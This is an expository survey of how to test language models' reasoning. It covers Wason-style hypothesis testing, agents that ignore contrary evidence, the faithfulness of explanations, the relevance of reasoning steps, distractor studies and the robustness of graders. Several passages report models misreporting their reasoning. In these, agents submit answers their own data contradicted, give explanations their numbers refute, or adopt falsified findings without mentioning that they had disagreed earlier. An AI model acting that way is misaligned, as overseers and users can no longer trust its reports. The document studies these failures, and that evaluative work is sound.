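In his classic 1960 experiment on seeking contrary evidence, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. Participants proposed other triples, learned whether each one fitted, and guessed the rule when they felt ready. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People who have a narrower rule in mind, such as "numbers that go up by two", will never learn that they are wrong if they propose only triples that fit it, such as 10, 12, 14.

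A test is compatible if the triple fits the player's current guess and incompatible if it doesn't. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio divides the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. Here is an invented game with Wason's rule:

| Turn | Current guess | Test | Fits the guess? | Fits the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up by two | 10, 12, 14 | Yes | Yes |
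| 2 | Goes up by two | 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Goes up by two | 1, 2, 7 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Increases | 3, 8, 20 | Yes | Yes |

The player ran one incompatible test and three compatible ones, so the ratio is about 0.33. Only the third test exposed the mistake, because the guess predicted "no" and the answer was "yes". Among Wason's 29 participants, the six whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, while the others averaged 0.24.

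Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play 80 such games with 16 different rules. In each game the model alternated between guessing and testing for 45 turns. A second model turned each guess into a short program, which then determined whether the next triple was compatible with it. To get the ratio for a model, they added up its tests over all the games, counting up to the first correct guess:

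I:C = (total incompatible tests) / (total compatible tests)

The paper tests eight models but counts them as eleven, because three played both with and without "thinking", meaning a reasoning trace before each reply. With instructions like Wason's, the models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. All of them ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

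Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first is an instruction to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. The second is an instruction to give two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The paper reports that these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but its detailed results show that this average covers only the six models that played with thinking. The five that played without thinking averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

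Thinking itself did not raise the ratio. For the three Qwen3 models that played both ways, the ratio fell while success rose:

| Model | Success, without → with thinking | Ratio, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |

Any gains from thinking did not come from a greater tendency to run incompatible tests. The prompts may also have helped in more than one way. For QwQ-32B, the "opposites" prompt raised success from 50% to 59%, but the ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. The ratio and success are linked in these data, but other causes, such as better guesses, may also have contributed.

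### When a test expected to succeed can refute a guess

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that compatible tests need not be a sign of bias. A player who proposes a triple that fits the guess expects a "yes", so a "no" refutes the guess just as surely as an unexpected "yes" to a triple that does not fit. Which kind of test can refute the guess depends on how the guess relates to the hidden rule.

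| Relation | Can a compatible test refute the guess? | Can an incompatible test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The guess is narrower than the rule | No | Yes |
| The guess is broader than the rule | Yes | No |
| Each covers some triples that the other doesn't | Yes | Yes |

Wason's game belongs in the first row, since the guess "goes up by two" is narrower than the rule "increases". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Many are broad, such as "at least one odd number", but their test games also include "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers", and only nine of the 200 whole numbers they drew on are cubes.

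Suppose the rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "contains a prime", another rule from the same set. The triple 4, 6, 7 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes the guess. The triple 4, 6, 8 doesn't fit the guess and also gets a "no", so the model learns nothing about whether the guess is too broad. In this game, a model with a ratio of zero would be testing sensibly.

A fairer measure would count a test as risky when the current guess and some remaining rival rule predict different answers. Jhaveri and colleagues could compute this from their data, because every starting triple fits four known rules. In the invented game, 1, 2, 7 was a risky test of "goes up by two" against "increases" because it fits only the second rule, while 10, 12, 14 was not risky because it fits both.

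### Whether agents respond to contrary evidence

The ratio covers what a model looks for, and leaves out what it does with the answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) looks at both in longer tasks. Its agents identified unknown molecules, worked out hidden circuits and ran physical simulations, among other things. The study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. For a closer analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned 626 of the traces into graphs:

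1. It labelled the messages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers. The results that tools returned counted as evidence.
2. It drew arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted, or from a hypothesis to its updated version. Every label and arrow needed a supporting quotation.
3. A program searched the graphs for set patterns. Evidence with no arrow to anything the agent later concluded counted as ignored. A contradiction with no later revision or alternative counted as unrepaired.

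In one unrepaired case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from spectra, which show, among other things, how many hydrogen atoms occupy similar positions. Its candidate, an isopropyl ester, should have produced a signal from six hydrogens, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but submitted that answer anyway because simulated spectra can contain errors. That may be true of simulations, but the agent had no evidence of an error here.

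Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. Both numbers are easy to misread. A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored even one result, so agents that gather more evidence have more chances to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, ignored some evidence in 81% of its traces, yet it also revised its beliefs most often, in 41%. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 35% and 13%. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent had nothing to revise because no evidence contradicted its hypothesis. The share of contradicted hypotheses that agents revised would be more informative.

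The graphs may also overstate how much evidence the agents ignored. The annotating model had instructions to leave out an arrow whenever it was uncertain, and evidence counts as ignored when an arrow is missing. In the paper's example, an agent received a list of 20 candidate molecules and supposedly never used it. But the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on candidates with a certain chemical group. The agent may have used the list badly, but it doesn't seem to have ignored it.

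Three experts checked the annotations of 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of them. They rarely objected to the same ones, however, so their agreement with one another was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.067). The study gives good reason to think that these agents often failed to follow up on evidence, but its percentages depend heavily on how the annotator drew the graphs.

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) used a more direct test, which compared an agent's explanation with its own numbers. The agents ran a simulated light detector in ice and looked for a way to distinguish two particles, muons and electrons, by when their light arrives. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation was that the light from electrons always arrives more spread out, but its own data showed the opposite at distances of 20 and 25 metres.

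In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models, agents defended a working result with an explanation that their data contradicted or did not support. The agent in one of the Claude runs checked a false hint in the prompt against the data and rejected it, but then claimed that muon light is intrinsically spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at one of the distances.

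Eulig proposes a failure test for such explanations. The tester derives a prediction from the explanation, such as "the spread is larger for electrons", and checks it in a setting the agent didn't use to support the explanation. If the data there show the opposite, the explanation fails. This takes at most one more simulation run, and in these cases the agents already had the data. The test caught four of the seven bad explanations. To catch the other three, Eulig had to compute a measure already known to separate the particles correctly, which a tester wouldn't have for a new problem.

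Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass if its predictions are correct in every case checked so far. One person classified the runs, using the final reports rather than the full traces, so the study is better evidence that the failure happens than of how often it happens.

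One explanation may not be enough to show that a model has reversed an earlier conclusion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) had agents interpret medical images and then showed them false findings. One agent first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After seeing a false finding attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the dome shape was gone, and cited the image. Agents that adopted a false finding almost never mentioned that they had disagreed with it earlier. In ten of the eleven groups of such cases none did, and in the other, 2 of 13 did. Someone who read only the second explanation would see a confident description of an image, so the tester has to keep the model's earlier conclusions for comparison.

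Some evidence suggests that models are also less likely than people to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Every model proposed such null hypotheses far less often than people did. A model could still test a positive hypothesis severely, since this finding concerns only which hypotheses models propose.

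### Whether stated reasons predict other answers

If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, that answer is correct but contradicts the explanation, which has therefore failed a test. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a measure called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and works out what the model should answer to related questions. Questions are excluded if the explanation implies no answer to them. Precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers as expected. If an explanation implies answers to six out of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83%.

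GPT-4, for instance, said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Reasoning traces written before the answer did not do much better than explanations written after it. As a control, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

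High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the reader might have predicted the answers anyway. Later researchers therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate

gain = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and *b* the share without it. If an explanation raises the share from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, and the gain is 30%. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain.

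For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no judgment about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the related question changed one or two details. Mayne and colleagues report that reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for the user. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

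Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got a less encouraging result. They looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to ordinary requests, edited the requests to find its cause, and tested whether the models' own explanations helped others predict the effect of an edit. The explanations of two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference from Mayne and colleagues' result is due to the tasks. This seems plausible, since an ordinary request has far more features that could matter than the handful listed in a patient profile.

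In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although its popularity had not changed.

Training can make traces more predictive, but how much they improve depends on the questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for traces that let another model predict their answers. In one setting they planted cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the predictor had to tell whether a cue had changed the answer. Its accuracy rose by 35 points in that setting and by 2 points on more varied related questions.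 A simulatability score therefore means little unless testers also report how they chose the related questions.

For longer answers, the tester also has to decide what to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that someone who reads that a news summary should include the key event can predict that a summary of an Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording.

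A model's stated reasons can predict its answers perfectly and still be bad reasons. Suppose a model writes "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers" and then says that every animal in Cork, cats included, has feathers. The stated reason predicts all of these answers, but the inference is still invalid.

### Counterexamples in mathematics

A counterexample can refute a mathematical claim, though no observation can. The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards is true for the first 40 values but false for *n* = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The claim rules something out because it is clear what a counterexample would be. The same is true of a theorem, even though it has no counterexamples. "The formula tends to give primes" is too vague for anyone to say what would refute it.

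Trying cases is a weak test unless the model chooses them well. A model that checks *n* = 1 to 10 has in a sense looked for contrary evidence, but it finds none. A better choice is *n* = 41, because 41 then divides all three terms. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests does not help here, because a model that tries *n* = 40 and expects a prime is running a compatible test, yet the result refutes the claim.

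Some claims can't be refuted by checking individual cases. If a trace states that there is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, checking odd numbers one by one will never show that the claim is wrong. Only a proof could. A grader should not mark the claim down for this, but should look at what argument the trace gives for it.

A counterexample can refute a step in an argument without refuting its conclusion. Suppose a trace argues that *n*² + *n* is always even because *n*² and *n* are both always even. The number 3 refutes both reasons, since 9 and 3 are odd, but the sum is still even for every whole number. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a counterexample to a step "local" and a counterexample to the conclusion "global". A grader has to look for local counterexamples too, because one who looked only for global ones would pass this argument.

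We can also use a model's stated method to predict its answers in mathematics. A model might answer that 7¹⁰⁰ ends in 1, with a trace that gives the reason that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. It should then give 9 as the last digit of 7¹⁰². If it doesn't, its first answer is still right, but the stated method is a poor guide to how it answers such questions.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether practice at seeking contrary evidence carries over to mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own number games played with the "opposites" prompt, then gave it competition problems. They told it when an answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The trained model eventually solved 60% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, compared with 33% for the original. On a harder set, it solved 40%, compared with 30%. The improvements for Qwen3-32B were too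 small to distinguish from chance.

These results show that the smaller model got better at moving on from a wrong answer, but not that it got better at finding the error. The testers refuted its wrong answers, and a model that only varied its attempts more would also have had more chances to reach the right one. BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models are given false statements to prove, is a harder test of finding errors because the model isn't told that the statement is false. When a model produces a counterexample there, a grader can check it without trusting the rest of the trace.

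## Whether the steps bear on the conclusion

A step can be valid but irrelevant to the question. If a model inserts "Pip lives in Cork" into the Pip trace, the argument remains valid, so a grader needs a separate test of relevance.

### Why validity is not enough

The logician C. I. Lewis defended explosion, the classical principle that anything follows from a contradiction, with an argument that also works for Pip:

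1. Pip is a wren and Pip is not a wren.
2. So Pip is a wren.
3. So either Pip is a wren or the moon is made of cheese.
4. But Pip is not a wren (from line 1).
5. So the moon is made of cheese.

Every step has a classically valid form, yet the premise is unrelated to the moon. Relevance logicians change the rules to exclude such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic*, most of them reject the last step, from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". Rejecting it is controversial because people use that form all the time.

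Relevance logics also have to satisfy a condition called variable sharing. One statement can imply another only if they share at least one propositional variable, a letter that stands for a whole statement. The contradiction about Pip shares no variable with the statement about the moon, so the contradiction can't imply that statement.

Variable sharing is too weak to test traces. Since one shared variable is enough, a set of premises can pass even if some of them, such as the one about Cork, contribute nothing. Lewis's argument also passes if a grader checks it in stages. Standefer points out in *Variable-sharing as relevance* that the contradiction shares a variable with the "or" statement, which shares one with the conclusion. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who did much to develop relevance logic, called the condition necessary "but by no means sufficient".

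Their method for recording which premises a proof uses is more helpful. We can number the four premises about Pip from 1 to 4, in their original order, and label each new statement with the numbers of the premises used to derive it. "Pip is a bird" gets the label {1, 3}, and "Pip has feathers" gets {1, 2, 3}. Neither label includes 4, so the proof doesn't use the premise about Cork.

A model could get around this by writing "Pip has feathers and lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers", which would add 4 to the label. Anderson and Belnap prevent it by allowing "and" to join two statements only if they have the same label. A grader who maps the links in a trace needs a similar rule.

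Relevance logic also helps with contradictory premises. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models a chain of rules from X0 to X5, the fact that X0 holds, and a statement that X2 is false. They asked whether X5 is true and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models trained to give short, direct answers usually replied "True" and scored almost zero. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

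Classical logic supports either answer here, but standard relevance logics support only "true", because the chain leads to X5 and nothing leads to its opposite. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their label is a convention, and the prompt did not explain it. The scores show that many models failed to flag the conflict, but a model can still reach "true" through relevant steps that follow from the premises.

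### Steps on a path to the answer

Researchers have used several working definitions of relevance, each with its own test.

| A step is relevant if | What the tester does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| It lies on a path from the premises to the conclusion | Maps which statements each step uses | No chain of uses connects the step to the conclusion |
| It makes the answer easier to predict | Compares the probability of the answer with and without the step | The probability does not rise |
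| Removing it leaves a gap | Deletes the step and rereads the trace | The later steps still have all they need |

The path test is exact when the tester knows the problem's dependency graph. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems in the style of iGSM and added quantities that lie off the solution path. In one, the solver has to find the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus. The campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion market than that (4), and there are four times as many meat markets as Zion markets. The answer is 16, or 1 in the problem's arithmetic modulo 5. The solver doesn't need the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus or the rule for counting seafood supermarkets, both of which the problem also gives.

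A trace passes their path test if it includes every required quantity and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. A stricter measure, step accuracy, requires every equation to be right. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant quantity to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Path accuracy also declined. Final-answer accuracy stayed higher, perhaps partly because arithmetic modulo 5 leaves only five possible answers.

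In ordinary traces, someone has to draw the graph, and the links are often uncertain. Off-path steps are also common in sound reasoning, yet the path test, unlike the iGSM checker, fails any trace that contains one.

### Steps that make the answer easier to predict

Conditional V-information measures how much a piece of text helps a model predict the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier give the formula as

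CVI(*t* → *a* | *q*) = −log *g*′(*a* | *q*) + log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*)

where *a* is the answer, *q* is the question along with any earlier steps, and *t* is the step being tested. One model, *g*′, learns to predict the answer without the step, and another, *g*, learns to predict it with the step. The V stands for the family of models that do the predicting. The result depends on what those models can make of the text, so a step may be informative for a strong model and useless to a weak one.

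Suppose the question is whether Pip has plims, the invented feature from earlier. With made-up probabilities and logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, a trace might look like this:

| Text added | Probability of "yes" afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.25 | |
| "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" | 0.50 | log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1 |
| "Pip lives in Cork" | 0.40 | log₂(0.40/0.50) = −0.32 |
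| "Pip is a bird, so Pip has plims" | 0.80 | log₂(0.80/0.40) = 1 |

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, used this measure in an early method for scoring traces. They calculated the gain from each step and took the lowest as the trace's informativeness score, so this trace would score −0.32. They measured the gain towards the model's own answer, correct or not. Unlike the measures of utility described earlier, theirs needs no answer key and can credit a relevant reason for a wrong conclusion.

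To test the method, they planted errors in reasoning chains and calculated the correlation between the scores and the presence of an error (Somers' D, where 1 means perfect separation). The correlation was 0.67 for irrelevant sentences, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier metric, and 0.68 for paraphrased repetitions, compared with 0.64. Earlier metrics were better at detecting word-for-word repetition, at 0.83 against 0.66. RECEVAL did worse on real traces, where its best correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was 0.36 on GSM8K problems.

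A step can have a high gain without being valid. "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has plims" would make the answer very easy to predict because it states the answer. RECEVAL therefore scores correctness separately. When a question is easy, even an essential step can have a gain close to zero. If the predicting model is already 95% sure of the answer, no step can add more than log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits.

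### Steps whose removal leaves a gap

Lee and Hockenmaier report that researchers often call a step redundant if removing it does not affect the reasoning. It is hard to decide how large a gap must be to count as affecting the reasoning. If a trace jumps from "Pip is a wren" to "Pip has feathers", most readers will fill in that Pip is a bird. Lee and Hockenmaier mention that the statement "A part of something is present in that something" is marked as necessary to an explanation in one set of annotations but not in another.

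Repetition can also make a necessary step look redundant. If a trace states twice that Pip is a bird, removing either copy leaves no gap, although the argument needs one of them. The tester has to remove both together, as with the two independent reasons for thinking that Pip has plims.

This test checks whether the written argument needs the step. Finding out whether the model would have answered differently without the step requires an experiment on the model.

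### Irrelevant text in the problem

Testers can also put irrelevant text into the problem and see whether it affects the reasoning. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one sentence to each of 100 grade-school problems. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver has to find Jessica's age. The added sentence says that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

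"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tests models on many versions of each problem, each with a different irrelevant sentence added. Of the problems that GPT-3.5-era models could solve without the added sentence, they solved no more than 18% in every version. This measure is strict, since a model with a 97% chance of solving each of 50 versions would solve all of them only 22% of the time if its errors were independent. Telling models that they could ignore irrelevant information improved accuracy. Added sentences that shared words with the problem affected accuracy differently from those that did not.

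In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added sentences to math problems that seem relevant but don't affect the answer, which they called "no-ops". In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. With no-ops added, accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini.

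Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi traces fit that explanation, since subtraction often follows a "but" in school problems. However, a pupil who expects every number in a problem to matter could make the same mistake. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) also notes that such studies don't show where in the model's computation the failure occurs. The traces do show the models subtracting for an irrelevant reason, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

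Newer models can ignore a lot of text if it is clearly separate from the problem. Islam and colleagues surrounded a four-step chain with up to 128 irrelevant rules, all about different made-up names. Nine of their 16 models never fell below 95%. The lowest score was 65%, for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 irrelevant rules.

Text that resembles the question can do more damage. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave seven reasoning models questions from eleven datasets with a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that another model had written to resemble the question. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores:

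| Dataset | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MultihopRAG (combining facts from documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |

The similar passage had the largest effect when the task was to find facts in documents, where a model has to decide which text to trust. In mathematics, it did no more harm than the other passages.

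The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, makes the problem sound worse than it is. The figure is for an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is calculated with a harmonic mean, which one very low score can greatly reduce. That model's score on a customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its drop would be 45% with an ordinary average over the eleven datasets.

These are mostly scores for answers, but grading a trace also requires knowing how the model used the added text. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned irrelevant details in images more often than the models they were built from, especially when they answered incorrectly. But mentioning a detail is not in itself a mistake. For example, a model has handled the five small kiwis well if it mentions them in its trace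 and says that they still count.

### Longer traces with the same content

Lee and colleagues also found that longer traces were less accurate when a problem contained irrelevant text. Models write more when a problem is hard for them, so the extra steps may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) separated length from difficulty by sampling many traces for the same question. They paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so it could not compare the results. For GSM8K problems, a program first checked that both traces performed the same operations in the same dependency order. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated the comparison for competition problems from MATH-500. The table shows how many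 percentage points more accurate the longer traces were on the MATH-500 problems.

| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason at length | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning models, length made almost no difference among traces with the same plan. The result in the last row changes sign with the judge, so it depends heavily on which traces the judge counts as having the same plan.

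In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote traces in a short and a long form. One problem starts with 6 toys, adds 8, removes 5 and doubles the rest. The short form is three equations, and the long form explains the same calculations in full sentences. A second program, used only for arithmetic, estimated whether a rewrite had kept the original's calculations, intermediate values and dependencies. A language model separately judged this on all eight benchmarks. The tested model then had to answer from a rewrite with the numbers hidden.

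The long forms typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when the language model judged equivalence. Wang and Reid report a gain in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but they count a gain if either of the two checks shows one. If the long forms had no effect and the two checks varied independently, about 21 combinations would still show a gain by chance.

Once the numbers were hidden, the long form also gave the tested model more information than the short form. In the toy problem, the short form became little more than a plus sign, a minus sign and a multiplication sign, while the long form still included the fact that someone gave toys away. When Wang and Reid hid numbers more thoroughly, the advantage of the long forms roughly tripled. The program was not a strict test of equivalence either. It combined several features, including length, and accepted long rewrites less often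 than short ones.

A separate test gives better evidence that length alone has little effect on accuracy. Wang and Reid padded short traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning, which changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. For every model, accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with real explanations of about the same length than with the padded traces.

A step can make an answer much easier to predict just by mentioning it, which is a problem for measuring relevance with V-information. An earlier version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports an experiment with quiz questions in which naming a possible answer in the trace made that answer at least 160,000 times as probable. This helped when the named answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

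### Dead ends, checks and restatements

Suppose a model has to decide whether 391 is prime. It tries to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 without success, then finds that 391 = 17 × 23. Only the last calculation is needed to show that 391 is not prime, and the six failed divisions may even have made that answer harder to predict.

If the number is instead 397, which is prime, the proof needs the same six divisions, plus divisions by 17 and 19. Before dividing, the model has no way to determine which kind of number it has. A grader who penalises the failed divisions for 391 is judging them with hindsight, and would prefer a model that happened to try 17 first.

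Checks that confirm a result pose a similar problem, because even a useful check can leave the conclusion unchanged. If the model multiplies 17 by 23 again and gets 391, the conclusion stays the same and the proof is formally no stronger. But if a model's first calculation is wrong one time in ten, nine out of ten good checks will change nothing. The grader should judge a check by whether it would have exposed an error, as multiplying again would. Writing "Let me double-check. Yes, that's right" would not, because it doesn't redo the calculation.

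Some evidence suggests that checks are useful. Wang and Reid had models label the extra material in the longer traces without knowing which answers were right. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, checking was more common when only the longer trace was right than when only the shorter one was. One kind of checking showed the same pattern in other reasoning models. This correlation doesn't prove that the checks caused the right answers, but it is a good reason not to treat them as waste.

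Restating or elaborating on earlier steps showed no such pattern in any group of models. A restatement can still help a person, for example by repeating a definition 200 lines after it first appeared, but whether it does should be tested on readers. A restatement neither strengthens nor weakens the argument, so it shouldn't affect a validity score.

RECEVAL scores a trace by its least informative step, which especially penalizes careful reasoning because one confirming check can determine the score for the whole trace. Developers who used such a score as a training reward could teach a model to leave out its checks. ReasonEval scores redundancy separately, which at least keeps such steps from counting as invalid.

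A fairer grader would first work out the purpose of each step. A step meant as a reason for the conclusion should support it, and subtracting the small kiwis does not. If a step is exploratory, the grader can ask whether it could have settled anything, given what the model had already established. Trying to divide 391 by 13 passes this test because it might have worked, but trying 4 after 2 has failed does not, because no odd number is divisible by 4.

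## Keeping presentation and correct answers apart from validity

Proof checkers can handle few ordinary traces, so people and language models do most of the grading. Both kinds of grader can mistake polished wording or a correct answer for a valid argument. A tester can check a grader for these mistakes by editing traces and seeing how its verdicts change.

### Two tests for a grader

In the first test, the tester rewrites a trace without changing its argument, and the verdict should stay the same. In the second, the tester breaks the argument but keeps the style and the final answer, and the verdict should change. Suppose some firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in three hours. The question is how many hours they need in total at the same rate.

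| Version | Solution | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | They raise 2,100 ÷ 3 = $700 an hour, so they need 6,300 ÷ 700 = 9 hours | Valid |
| New presentation | Clearly, since 2,100 ÷ 3 = 700, the hourly total is $700. Reaching $6,300 therefore takes exactly 6,300 ÷ 700 = 9 hours | Valid |
| Broken argument | They raise 2,100 ÷ 3 = $700 an hour, so they need 700 ÷ 100 + 2 = 9 hours | Invalid |

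A grader that accepts everything passes the first test but fails the second. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a similar pattern in two process reward models, which are trained to give each step of a trace a numerical score. Both models ignored changes in style but detected logical faults inconsistently.

A verdict can also change for the wrong reason. A grader might reject the third solution because it judges 9 to be the wrong answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores the reason a grader gives for an objection.

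Chance is another complication, because many graders change some verdicts when they get the same text twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by calculating

excess = *c* − *r*

where *c* is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the tester resends the original and *r* is the share that stay the same after the rewrite. If 96% of verdicts survive a repetition and 88% survive a change of tone, the tone accounts for about 8 points.

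### Flaws planted behind correct answers

The largest application of the second test is VAIR, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took mathematics problems with sound solutions, mostly at school or competition level, and made 1,001 flawed versions that still end in the original answer. They planted four kinds of flaw:

- Missing premise (258 cases): they deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution relies on something the problem no longer states.
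- Missing reasoning (228): they deleted a necessary step from the solution.
- Shuffled reasoning (259): they put the steps in random order.
- Circular reasoning (256): a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a solution that asserts the answer without deriving it.

The firefighter problem comes from this collection. Its circular solution cites a "Principle of Constant Proportionality" and calls the answer of nine hours "axiomatically certain", but never works out an hourly rate. GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, flagged the missing rate and described the explanation as too abstract, but still marked the solution correct because the answer was right.

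Graders gave each solution a score from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. There were two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contained the original sound solutions, and the other contained solutions with both faulty reasoning and wrong answers. Nine models and 195 people did the grading. These are some of the detection rates on the flawed solutions with correct answers:

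| Grader | Flaws detected |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| People | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

The controls show that the models were not simply lenient or careless. Every model took off points for at least 97% of the solutions with wrong answers, and gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound ones, depending on the model. Gemini wrote the solutions with wrong answers, and its style might have made them easy to spot. When Sun and colleagues had it imitate the style of the original solutions, five models still detected between 88.8% and 99.6% of the errors.

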